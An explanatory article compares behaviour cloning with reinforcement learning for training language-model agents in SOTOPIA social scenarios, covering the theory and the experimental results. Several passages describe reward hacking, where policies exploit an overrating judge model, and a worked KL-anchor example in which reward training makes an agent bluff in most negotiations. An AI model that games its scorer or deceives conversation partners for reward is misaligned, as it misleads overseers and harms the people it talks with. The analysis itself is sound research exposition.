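# Behaviour cloning versus reinforcement learning for training language-model agents to pursue social goals

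## Two ways to train a model to pursue a goal in conversation

Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning can both train a language model to achieve a goal in conversation, such as selling an item near its asking price or persuading a friend to take a trip. In behaviour cloning, the model learns to imitate recorded conversations held by people or by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model holds its own conversations, a scorer rates them, and training makes the utterances that earned more reward more likely. Both methods predate today's language models. Behaviour cloning goes back to work on self-steering vehicles in the late 1980s, and one of the main reinforcement learning algorithms now used for dialogue was developed on simulated robots and video games.

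Developers usually use both methods. Behaviour cloning takes few resources and trains stably, but it doesn't measure whether what the model says achieves the goal. Reinforcement learning does, through a reward score, but the model can learn to score well without achieving the goal the score is meant to measure. How much reinforcement learning adds to cloning, and how serious its drawbacks are, depends a good deal on who or what does the scoring.

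### What makes a goal social

A social goal is an outcome that depends on another party's response. In an example from *SOTOPIA-π*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), Sam wants his friend Mia to join a weekend trip, but she likes her routines and has already declined once. Sam succeeds only if she changes her mind, so nobody can judge whether he said the right thing without knowing how she reacts to it.

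In an algebra problem, the solver has all the necessary information, a program can check the answer, and a wrong step usually spoils the result. Sam has much less information. He does not know whether Mia has a real engagement or just dislikes travelling with him, and the text that the model receives lists her goal as "Unknown". The best thing to say also depends on the listener. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. An appeal to good manners may work on a partner who values conformity, while a more caring partner may respond better to hearing how the texting makes the other person feel.

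Success also has several dimensions. Sam could wear Mia down until she agrees and lose a friend by doing so. A single utterance is also only loosely linked to the final result. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) make this point central to their argument in *SOTOPIA-RL* for designing rewards differently in social tasks. A misleading claim in a negotiation can secure a better deal, and a tactful reply can come just before a refusal that would have happened anyway. In maths, correct intermediate steps are normally part of what makes the answer correct, so a good result is better evidence about the quality of the steps.

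All this means that somebody has to build a scorer, because no answer key exists.

### The two objectives

The speaker has a private goal g. The history sₜ is everything the speaker can see at turn t: the scenario, the profiles and the conversation so far. The speaker produces an utterance aₜ, the partner answers with bₜ, and adding both to sₜ gives the next history sₜ₊₁. When the conversation τ ends, a scorer reads it and returns a number R(τ, g), such as a rating from 0 to 10 of how far Sam got what he wanted. The model being trained is the policy π(aₜ | sₜ, g), which gives each possible next utterance a probability. An utterance is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

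Strictly speaking, this is a partially observable problem, because the true state includes the partner's goals, beliefs and emotions, which the speaker never sees. Yu and colleagues use a common simplification for training and treat the visible history plus the speaker's own goal as the whole state.

Behaviour cloning minimises this loss, summed over the turns that the demonstrator (the person or model being imitated) took:

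L(π) = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

If the policy gave the demonstrator's next word a probability of one half, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At one in a hundred, it adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest where the policy did not predict what the demonstrator did. Each gradient step adjusts the model's parameters to make the demonstrator's words more likely in that context and other continuations less likely. The formula does not include R, so training treats a line that ruined the deal the same as a line that closed it, provided both are in the data.

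Reinforcement learning maximises the average score over conversations that the policy itself holds:

J(π) = E[ R(τ, g) ], with τ drawn from conversations between π and its partner

No one can differentiate through Mia, so the algorithm estimates the gradient from samples. The usual estimate averages the following quantity over the sampled conversations:

Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

Here ∇ log π is the direction that makes the utterance more likely, and Aₜ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the conversation went after aₜ than expected from sₜ. The update makes the utterance more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

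The two gradients are nearly the same expression. Reinforcement learning becomes cloning if every Aₜ is 1 and the turns come from the demonstrator's conversations instead of the policy's. The methods therefore differ in whose conversations the model trains on and whether the outcome sets the weight. A cloned model sees only histories that the demonstrator's turns led to, so its small errors can lead it into conversations unlike any in its training data. Cloning also never gives a turn a negative weight, so the model can learn what the demonstrator says but is never trained to avoid a particular remark that people receive badly.

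### PPO and GRPO

Updating a policy several times on one batch of conversations with the plain gradient can change it so much that the batch no longer represents the conversations it would produce. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits this change. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, multiply the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities by the advantage, and give no credit for improvement from pushing the ratio outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, that band gave an average score of 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. Without a limit, the average was −0.39, worse than the random policy. To estimate advantages, PPO normally trains a second network, the value function, which predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished sequence.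 For language models, this takes a lot of memory and computation because the value network is typically about as large as the policy, according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The network is also hard to train to predict accurately at every token, because the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in the same work, removes the value network. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, the scorer rates each, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. Because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the rest of its group, practitioners often draw far more samples per prompt than with other methods, as the textbook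 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. DeepSeek drew 64 per maths question, and Yu and colleagues drew 16 per conversational turn. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if every answer in the group succeeds, or every answer fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

Conversation adds a complication because the members of a group need a common starting point. One can hold the history fixed and sample alternative replies at a single turn, or play the whole conversation several times from the start. The second method measures the result that matters, but the histories diverge after the first exchange and the partner's replies also vary, so part of any difference in score is due to luck.

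### One turn, trained both ways

To train the clone, Wang and colleagues convert, for example, the third turn of Sam's conversation with Mia into an input-output pair. The input contains the scenario, both profiles, Sam's goal (with a hint that he may offer material benefits) and the first two turns, in which Sam invites Mia and she refuses, mentioning commitments she cannot get out of and suggesting another weekend. The output is Sam's next move, stored as a small data record containing the action type, here "speak", and his words. He says he understands completely, but that sharing expenses would make the trip cheaper for both of them, more people would mean more fun, and she won't regret it.

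Training raises the probability of that recorded reply even though it is mediocre, because the loss doesn't measure the quality of the reply. The reply passes over the commitments and ignores the other weekend, which was the closest Mia came to giving him an opening.

The rewarded model starts from the same input but has no target to copy. It writes several candidate replies, and a reward model trained to predict an utterance's score rates each one. The following example shows what GRPO would do with four candidates, using rewards invented for illustration.

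| Sam's reply to the refusal | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Asks when her commitments end and offers to leave after them | 0.8 | +1.4 |
| Argues from shared costs and more fun (the line the clone copies) | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Accepts her suggestion of another weekend | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Complains that she always has an excuse | 0.1 | −1.4 |

The mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.25, which give the values in the last column. The line that gets a full push in cloning gets only a slight one here, and most of the change makes the model more likely to ask about Mia's calendar and less likely to complain. But these updates depend on the rewards. If one candidate had falsely told Mia that Sam had already paid for her room, and the reward model had rated it 0.9, the lie would have received the largest push.

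Rewarding a single reply during a conversation requires an estimate of how much that reply will contribute to the final result. This is the credit assignment problem. Yu and colleagues have a language model read finished conversations and divide the credit among the utterances. They then train the reward model to predict those labels from the history alone, so it can score a reply before the conversation ends. Other designs play the conversation to its end and pass the final score back to every turn.

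### The range between imitation and reward

Plain cloning and online reinforcement learning are opposite ends of a range, and much published work falls between them. *DeepSeekMath* writes the common training methods as one gradient formula, in which only the source of the data and the weight on each example differ between methods. Adapted to conversation, the range looks like this.

| Method | Whose utterances | Weight on each |
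|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | The demonstrator's | 1 |
| Cloning of filtered conversations | The demonstrator's | 1 if the conversation scored well, otherwise 0 |
| Filtered self-training | The model's own, collected before the update | 1 if the conversation scored well, otherwise 0 |
| Preference optimisation | Usually the model's own, in pairs | Positive for the better of the pair, negative for the worse |
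| Online reinforcement learning | The current policy's, renewed as it changes | Graded by reward, positive or negative |

Filtering conversations by score already acts as a crude reward. In *SOTOPIA-π*, OpenAI's GPT-4 demonstrates each task by playing both characters in ten conversations, and separately rates how far each character achieved its goal. Wang and colleagues keep the two best conversations for each character, plus others in which both characters score above the lower of two averages, the task's and the whole collection's. What they call behaviour cloning therefore belongs in the second row of the table. For filtered self-training, which they call self-reinforcement, they keep the top fifth of the model's own conversations. They class this as offline reinforcement learning, although the update is ordinary imitation of the conversations kept. Neither label is wrong, but a reader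 learns little from a method's name without knowing whose utterances were used and what decided their weight.

Preference optimisation goes further than filtering by also giving the model negative examples. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes two replies to the same history and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, with no separate reward model. In the standard recipe, however, the pairs come from a frozen earlier version of the model, so they resemble its current replies less and less as training proceeds. In DeepSeek's maths experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, training on filtered fresh samples worked no better than training on filtered old ones at first, but clearly better later. GRPO, which also lowers the probability of wrong answers, beat both. These results are only suggestive for conversation, because success in the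 maths experiments was judged by correct answers, which social tasks don't have.

Nearly every reinforcement learning pipeline for language models starts from a behaviour-cloned model. Yu and colleagues first train their policy on conversations between two copies of GPT-4o so that it can produce coherent dialogue, and DeepSeek likewise began from a model fine-tuned on worked solutions. This is partly because training can reinforce only what the policy happens to say. If no candidate reply asks Mia about her commitments, no reward can favour asking. DeepSeek's results also suggest this limit. Reinforcement made the right answer more common among a model's samples, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of many samples was right. *Rewarding the Unlikely* is one later attempt to overcome that limit.

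Many pipelines also penalize the model during training for moving away from the clone. An experiment that compares imitation with reinforcement is therefore usually comparing a clone with the same clone after further training on rewards. Much of the reinforced model's skill may come from the demonstrator, so the fair measure of what the reward contributed is the difference in skill between the reinforced model and the clone.

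### The SOTOPIA environment

Many experiments on this question use SOTOPIA, a simulated social world built by Zhou and colleagues. Each task consists of a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each character. In one scenario, two friends are camping on a cold night. One friend's goal is to keep the only blanket, and the other's is to get the first to share it. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios, mostly from short situations in existing datasets, and the researchers corrected them by hand and threw out a tenth.

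Each of the 40 characters has an age, a job, a personality, values and a secret. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see each other's full profile except the secret, acquaintances see a few public facts, and strangers see nothing. At each turn a character may speak, make a gesture, perform a physical action, do nothing or leave. The conversation ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns, a limit chosen because people who tried the tasks normally finished within it.

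A judge model then rates each character on seven dimensions. The last column below shows a sample rating from the instructions that Yu and colleagues gave their human raters. In that example, Donovan wants to see a comedy, his friend Noah prefers something else, and Donovan persuades him with a compromise and an offer of bubble tea.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates | Donovan |
|---|---|---|---|
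| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal | 9 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character | 9 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important | 2 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship, or its standing, got better or worse | 3 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost (here, the price of the tea) | −1 |
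| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away something it wanted to hide | 0 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke moral rules or laws | 0 |

Papers often report an overall score, the plain average of the seven dimension scores. Because two dimensions are capped at 0 and two at 5, the highest possible average is about 5.7. Donovan's near-perfect evening averages 3.1. The goal score, in the first row, matters most for training.

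The environment has 90 scenarios, each of which Zhou and colleagues combined with five pairs of characters to make 450 tasks. Later papers tend to count each scenario as one task, which gives 90 tasks, 14 of them hard. Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both use 14 hard scenarios. Zhou and colleagues originally selected 20 hard combinations of scenario and characters by looking for the widest gap between the best that any tested model might do and the worst that GPT-4 might do, so "hard" means difficult for a model of 2023.

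The original judge of these conversations was GPT-4, working from the same instructions as human raters. For the goal score, it had to restate the character's goal, reason about how far the character had got, and then give a whole number. In conversations where models played the characters, its goal scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the human average (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation was lower on subtler dimensions, at 0.33 for social rules and 0.22 for secrets, and when GPT-4 disagreed with people, it more often rated too high than too low. Wang and colleagues trained on the goal score partly because agreement was best there. But Zhou and colleagues measured that agreement on models that had not been trained to raise the judge's scores, and it may not hold for models that have.

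The goal score also depends on both speakers. Zhou and colleagues found that a strong model does worse with a weak partner. In one task, GPT-4 kept asking which friends the two had in common, and its partner kept failing to answer. Wang and colleagues test their models against GPT-3.5, while Yu and colleagues use a clone or GPT-4o, so a 7 in one paper is not equivalent to a 7 in the other.

On the 20 hardest tasks, with GPT-4 as the judge, people averaged a goal score of 6.15 when they talked to each other and 5.95 when they talked to GPT-4. GPT-4 averaged 4.85 when it talked to people, and used nearly three times as many words per turn as they did. It sometimes bargained naively. When told to buy something for $454, it might open by offering exactly $454, so any concession would take it over its target, whereas a human buyer opened at $400. GPT-4 was also the demonstrator in *SOTOPIA-π*,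 and a model that imitates it faithfully will copy this opening offer too.

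## What theory predicts for long conversations

One clumsy remark early in a conversation can lead a cloned agent into situations its demonstrations didn't cover, which makes its next mistake more likely. Researchers in robotics and game playing have long studied how much damage this can do over many steps, but the answer depends on assumptions that a conversation may not meet. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem but has difficulties that cloning doesn't.

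### How a clone's errors add up

The standard result comes from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a conversation has T turns and a bad turn costs at most 1. Let εₜ be the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator at turn t of the demonstrator's own conversations, and let ε be the average of these chances over all T turns. Until the clone's first departure, the two speakers are in the same conversation, so these error rates apply. After it, training puts no limit on what the clone does, and in the worst case every remaining turn costs 1. A first slip at turn t then costs T − t + 1, and the total extra cost is at most

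Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = εT²

With ε = 0.03 and T = 20, the limit is 0.03 × 400, or 12 lost turns out of 20. A clone reaches that limit only if all its errors fall on the opening line, so that it opens badly in 60% of conversations and never recovers. If the errors are spread evenly, it has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of completing 20 turns without an error. If it never recovered from its first error, it would then lose about 5.2 turns on average, which is less than half the limit but about a quarter of the conversation.

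*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The clone holds the conversations itself, and the demonstrator supplies its own reply to each history the clone reaches. These replies are added to the training data, the clone trains again on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The clone therefore learns how to respond in the situations that its own replies lead to.

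If the clone's error rate on its own histories is ε, its extra cost is now at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong turn can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with a conversation that the demonstrator handles alone and gives its turns to the clone one at a time. Each of the T changes adds at most u times the chance of an error. With u = 1, the bound in the example is 0.6 turns' cost instead of 12.

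A good speaker can smooth over an awkward phrase in the next turn, so u is small for that mistake. But u can be close to T for mistakes that are hard or impossible to undo, such as revealing a secret or agreeing to a bad deal, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than the one for plain cloning. DAgger also needs a demonstrator available throughout training, which is affordable if the demonstrator is a language model but much less so if it is a skilled human negotiator.

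### The case that cloning is enough

The quadratic bound holds ε fixed as conversations get longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this is too pessimistic for cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss used to train language models.

Their argument treats the whole conversation as the unit. Adding up the log loss over the turns is equivalent to fitting the probability of the entire sequence of replies, and the error in that fit shrinks with the number of training conversations, whatever their length. Now suppose that the demonstrator always gives the same reply to the same history. The clone's conversation and the demonstrator's are identical up to their first disagreement, so the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whichever speaker's conversations one examines. The move from the demonstrator's histories to the clone's therefore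 adds no further error. If the total score lies between 0 and R, the clone loses at most R times the chance of any disagreement. With n training conversations, this gives

J(demonstrator) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent and δ is the chance that the bound fails. T does not appear. In the earlier example, the clone slips at least once in 46% of conversations, which on a goal score from 0 to 10 costs at most 4.6 points. More training conversations reduce that 46%, and the theorem's guarantee is the same for long conversations as for short ones.

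Social dialogue meets some of the conditions for this result. Language models use the same parameters at every turn, which keeps |Π| from growing with conversation length. A single goal score has a fixed range, but if each turn earned a separate reward, R would grow with T and the loss could grow in proportion to length. The assumption of a consistent demonstrator is less realistic, because people and language models both vary their replies. Foster and colleagues extend the result to variable demonstrators, but the error then shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it can take four times as many conversations instead of twice as many.

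The most doubtful condition is that the model can represent the demonstrator exactly. A small model may lack the capacity to copy GPT-4, and no model can copy a person who relies on tone of voice or shared memories that the transcript leaves out. Experiments by Foster and colleagues suggest that this condition matters. Their clones of a simulated walker and an Atari player fell no further behind the expert as the task got longer. In a simple language task, closing brackets in the right order, the clones did get worse with length, which the researchers attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex policy. Conversation is probably more like the bracket task, because later turns have to be consistent with what the speaker promised earlier.

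In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) analysed models that cannot represent their demonstrator's policy. They found that as sequences get longer, next-token prediction falls further behind the best policy such a model could represent. A more robust version keeps the gap's growth roughly proportional to length, and no objective of the same kind can do better. The data contain enough information to avoid this growth altogether, but extracting it may take too much computation. This is one reason to let the learner interact during training. As *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) explains, the learner then meets the situations it will face later and can learn to recover from its mistakes.

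Foster and colleagues also constructed a case in which receiving the value of each available action speeds up learning by an arbitrarily large factor if the learner is acting for itself. The same values give no such benefit when they are attached to the demonstrator's recorded actions. Foster and colleagues concede that their constructions of this kind are somewhat contrived. Still, the case is a theoretical reason to score the model's own conversations, as reinforcement learning does, and not just add scores to a demonstrator's transcripts.

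### When a guess becomes evidence

Even a perfect clone can go wrong if the demonstrator knew something that the transcript omits. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the records correctly learns that the opened box contains the prize. If the model must choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks at random. But its choice enters the history as a demonstrator's would, so the model predicts a prize with certainty when the real chance is one half.

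The model goes wrong when it treats its own uninformed choice as if an informed person had made it. It should learn from the consequences of its actions without treating its choice of them as evidence, which in causal inference is called treating the actions as interventions.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, of which the best paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an imitator treats its own choices as the demonstrator's, it counts each choice of a machine as six-to-one evidence that the machine is the best, and a loss as only three-to-one evidence against. Its odds that a machine is the best therefore double each time it picks that machine and loses. In three runs of 20 pulls, two such imitators settled on bad machines. Three others, which did not count their own choices as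 evidence, all ended up playing mostly the best machine.

In recorded conversations, a friend who says "I know money is tight" usually does know. A clone playing Sam might say that line to Mia as a plausible guess and then continue as if the guess were an established fact. Ortega and colleagues point out that this bias persists however large the model or the dataset is, which distinguishes it from ordinary drift. Correcting it requires a demonstrator who responds to the model's own histories, as in DAgger. The bias does little harm when the other speaker quickly reveals the truth, as Mia might by replying that money isn't the problem, but a guarded negotiator is less likely to do so. Reinforcement learning gives some protection because a policy that relies on false guesses tends to get less reward, provided the scorer penalises the results.

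### Measurements of drift

Recent work has measured drift in language models on non-social tasks. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (December 2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues studied coding agents that fix software bugs over dozens of turns. The student models had been trained to imitate an expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran each model 50 times on ten bugs, turned the history at every turn into a vector, and measured the distance between the students' histories and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close together. However, this measure also counts a student as drifting when it fixes a bug by a different but equally good route.

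Their remedy, a variant of DAgger, provides better evidence that drift does harm. A student starts fixing a bug, the expert takes over at a random turn, and the student trains on the expert's part if the final fix passes the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the larger student initially solved 31.2%. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0%, while training on a mixture of 961 corrected runs and 961 complete ones raised it to 39.0%, with fewer than two thirds as many examples.

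In the same experiments, the larger student's performance fell sharply when it trained only on its own successful runs, even after the researchers had removed runs with repetitive loops. Some runs had passed the tests even though the agent spent long stretches reading the same files over and over. A filter based on the final result keeps such runs, and a filter based on the goal score would also keep a tedious conversation that happened to end in agreement.

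For dialogue itself, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derived a bound for training on fixed conversation histories and a matching one for training with a simulated user. A policy that practises with a simulator sees its own histories, but they are histories of talking to the simulator. Let δₜ measure how far the simulator's probabilities for its next reply differ from a real user's. The gap between the policy's simulated and real performance is at most

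R_max · Σₜ (T − t) δₜ, with t running from 0 to T − 1

where R_max is the largest reward available at one turn. For T = 20 the weights add up to 210, so a constant mismatch of 0.03 allows a gap of 6.3 times R_max. Reinforcement learning therefore has a quadratic term of its own, which comes from the partner model instead of the policy. The growth is milder when the only reward comes at the end, as in the researchers' own experiments. The same reasoning then gives a limit that grows in proportion to the number of turns, here 0.6 times the final reward.

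They tested the idea on document editing and maths tutoring with a small model, Gemma 3 4B. They scored the editing with BLEU, which measures overlap with a target text.

| Training of the dialogue model | Editing (BLEU) | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Rewards on fixed histories | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Rewards with an uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
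| Rewards with a calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

The most instructive result is in editing, where practising with the uncalibrated simulator left the model worse than it had been before any training. To calibrate the simulator, the researchers had it clone the user's side of thousands of conversations, so this method uses cloning to build the partner and rewards to train the speaker. But a larger language model had played the user in those conversations, and the results don't show that the simulator resembles people. The maths gain from calibration, 2.2 points, is also smaller than the variation between runs with the uncalibrated simulator. None of the trained models in the table is an ordinary clone, so the experiment compares ways of using rewards but doesn't compare rewards with imitation.

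### One score for twenty turns

A single final score gives little information about which turn earned it. Suppose chance adds independent variation to the final score at every turn, with a standard deviation of half a point. Over 20 turns, the standard deviation of the final score is 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2 points. If a certain remark raises the score by half a point on average, separating that effect from chance by two standard errors takes about 160 conversations with the remark and 160 without it. If a scorer could isolate the one turn, eight of each would be enough. The final score requires 20 times as many conversations because it includes the variation from all 20 turns.

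With only a handful of conversations per task, an update will often reinforce a blunder because the conversation went well anyway, or discourage a good remark because the partner was stubborn. These errors average out over many updates, but this takes more sampling. A value function or a score for each utterance reduces the noise but introduces its own mistakes, and the consistent ones do not average out.

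Training also favours conversations that the scorer overrates. If a score is the true quality plus an error, the highest-scoring conversations tend to have both high quality and a favourable error. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4's goal scores had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings. If the human ratings are the truth and GPT-4's errors are random and normally distributed, about half of the apparent advantage of conversations selected for high scores is real (0.71² ≈ 0.5). This calculation applies to choosing among existing conversations. A policy in training can also produce new kinds of conversation in which the scorer's error is larger than any in the original sample. Later sections describe cases where models have done so.

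### What an anchor does

The usual protection is to penalise the policy for moving away from the clone. For a single choice of utterance a, training maximises

Σₐ π(a) r(a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_clone)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own choices, of log[π(a)/π_clone(a)]. It is zero when the two agree, and β sets how much each unit of difference costs. Define a new policy,

π*(a) = π_clone(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

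where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting r(a) = β log[π*(a)/π_clone(a)] + β log Z turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π = π*. So π* is optimal, and any other policy falls short by β times its divergence from π*. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the same identity for sequential decisions, where the divergences add up over the steps. For a conversation, r(a) must then include the anchored value of everything that follows.

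Suppose a clone in a negotiation makes an honest offer with probability 0.9 and bluffs with probability 0.1. An honest offer earns a reward of 5 and a bluff earns 8. At β = 1, the odds of a bluff are (0.1/0.9) × e³, or about 2.2 to 1, so the optimal policy bluffs 69% of the time. At β = 3, it bluffs 23% of the time. The table also includes a clone that bluffs once in a thousand offers.

| β | Optimal rate of bluffing if the clone bluffs 10% of the time | If the clone bluffs 0.1% of the time |
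|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 1 | 69% | 2% |
| 3 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 13% | 0.1% |

The demonstrator's honesty therefore matters as much as the strength of the penalty. But the formula has no term for honesty, so the anchor would suppress a kind question that the demonstrator seldom thought to ask just as much as an equally rare and equally rewarded bluff. A developer who raises β to prevent bluffing therefore gives up some of the improvements that reinforcement learning was supposed to find.

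The anchor's usefulness is also limited by how accurately the clone imitates the demonstrator. Even if the demonstrator never bluffs, finite data cannot prove it, so a cautious learner will give bluffing some probability. If the clone bluffs 1% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 bluffs 17% of the time, whereas a policy anchored to the real demonstrator would never bluff. The problem is worse in unfamiliar situations, where there is less evidence about what the demonstrator would never do.

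*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) summarises anchoring a policy to such an imitator as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". It proposes a pessimistic imitator instead, which gives an action substantial probability only when it is confident that the demonstrator might take it. The principle then becomes "Don't do anything I might never do", and a sufficiently pessimistic imitator constrains the policy at least as tightly as the demonstrator would. However, such an imitator may rule out almost every action and have to keep asking a person for help, which would often be impractical in a live conversation.

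### Can a clone outperform its demonstrator?

With unlimited data, the cloning loss is lowest when the clone's probabilities match the demonstrator's exactly. With the same partners, the clone then produces the same distribution of conversations as the demonstrator and earns the same average score. By this argument, an imperfect clone will usually score lower, and only a method that uses rewards can score higher than the demonstrator.

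The argument is correct for plain cloning of everything the demonstrator does, but developers can get around it in simple ways, such as filtering. For example, a demonstrator might use two openings equally often, one that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 30% of the time, for an average of 50%. If a developer keeps only the successful conversations, 70% of them use the better opening, and a clone trained on them succeeds 58% of the time. Repeating the process with the clone's own conversations brings its success rate closer to 70%, but can't raise it further because no conversation contains a better opening.

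A clone can also average out its demonstrator's mistakes. If a demonstrator gives the best reply 60% of the time and otherwise makes scattered errors, a clone that always picks its most probable reply will give the best one every time. This removes only random errors. A clone would still copy consistent ones, such as GPT-4's habit of offering exactly its target price.

Cloning data of mixed quality can also make a good model worse. Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSURE*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on public collections of chatbot conversations and had GPT-4 grade its answers to general, non-social questions. The original model scored 7.13 out of 10. Ordinary cloning of ShareGPT, a collection of mixed quality, reduced this to 6.08. When the researchers gave less weight to examples with unusually high loss, training on the same data raised the score to 7.83 instead. This method uses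 no reward, so better weighting of the demonstrations may provide some of the gain that people attribute to reinforcement learning.

Filtering multiplies the probability of an opening by its success rate, and the anchored optimum multiplies it by exp(r/β), so both leave an utterance with zero probability at zero. But a language model gives almost every sentence some small probability, and a conversation can combine familiar moves in an order that the demonstrator never used. In principle, reinforcement learning can therefore far outperform the demonstrator if useful combinations occur often enough during training for the scorer to reward them.

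### What a reward adds to likelihood

A reward model often learns from the same kind of human data that could have trained the policy directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why training a reward model first helps. Passing data through a reward model can lose information, and neither this step nor sampling from the policy can create any. They proved that if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences, and optimisation is perfect, then training a reward model and optimising the policy against it gives the same result as fitting the policy to the preferences directly.

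They also showed that negative examples add nothing on their own. In its simplest form, one method raises the probability of the demonstrator's replies and lowers that of the model's own samples, but on average this produces exactly the same update as cloning. To add anything, the negative examples have to be chosen by judging the quality of the replies.

Training a reward model first does help in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts with and without this step, using the same preference data and the same algorithm, DPO. The version that sampled fresh summaries and ranked them with a reward model did better. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for fresh samples barely changed the result, which counts against the idea that more samples make the optimisation easier. Of the several explanations the researchers tested, the one that held up was that judging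 a summary is simpler than writing one. A learner can find a simple rule for judging from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that do well by such a rule. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one of equal size.

For some social goals, judging is clearly easier than doing. Anyone can read the final price of a used car, but negotiating a good price takes skill. For other goals, the advantage is less obvious. To judge whether Sam's reply to Mia was tactful, a scorer needs much the same understanding of Mia that Sam needed to write it. The equivalence theorem also covers only rewards learned from the same data. A sale price, or a listener's report that they changed their mind, adds information about what works that refitting the old conversations can't supply. The theoretical case for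 reinforcement learning is therefore strongest when the reward comes from an actual outcome, and weaker when it comes from a model's rating of the transcript.

### What theory cannot settle

The most important quantities in these formulas are unknown. Nobody can determine from theory how often a social mistake is recoverable, which in the example above makes the difference between losing 0.6 turns and losing 12. Nobody knows how much simulated partners differ from real ones in persuasion or comforting either, or how a judge's errors change once a policy trains against them. Most of the results are also upper limits. A method with a worse limit can still do better on ordinary conversations, so comparing limits doesn't show which method a developer should use.

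Theory also cannot determine what the reward should be. The anchored policy that bluffs 69% of the time is optimal for the score it received, but whether that counts as success depends on whether the score should have been 8.

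## Simulated social scenarios: imitation against rewards for single utterances

Since 2024, several teams have trained a model to imitate a stronger one on SOTOPIA-style tasks, then trained this clone further with rewards. The best version of each method raised the goal score above the clone's, usually by a third of a point to one and a half points out of 10. The gains were smaller in human ratings than in judge models' ratings, and reward training helped less when the clone was already good.

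### A clone that its judge overrated

For *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to imitate GPT-4, then the strongest model in SOTOPIA. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training tasks from everyday situations in three existing datasets, and nobody screened them by hand. Each round of training used 1,000 conversations on 100 tasks. GPT-4 scored both those conversations and the final tests.

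The last two columns of the table give two ratings of the same 28 conversations per model, one by GPT-4 and one by people.

| Model | All tasks, GPT-4 as judge | Hard tasks, GPT-4 as judge | Hard tasks, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 5.07 | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| Filtered self-training | 5.83 | 3.96 | 3.32 |
| Cloning | 7.27 | 4.82 | 3.55 |
| Cloning, then filtered self-training | 7.62 | 5.71 | 4.29 |
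| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

On all tasks, cloning raised the score by 2.2 points and filtered self-training alone raised it by less than 0.8, probably because even the best fifth of a weak model's conversations contain little worth learning. Filtered self-training worked better on a model that had already learned from GPT-4, and cloning followed by filtered self-training matched GPT-4's score.

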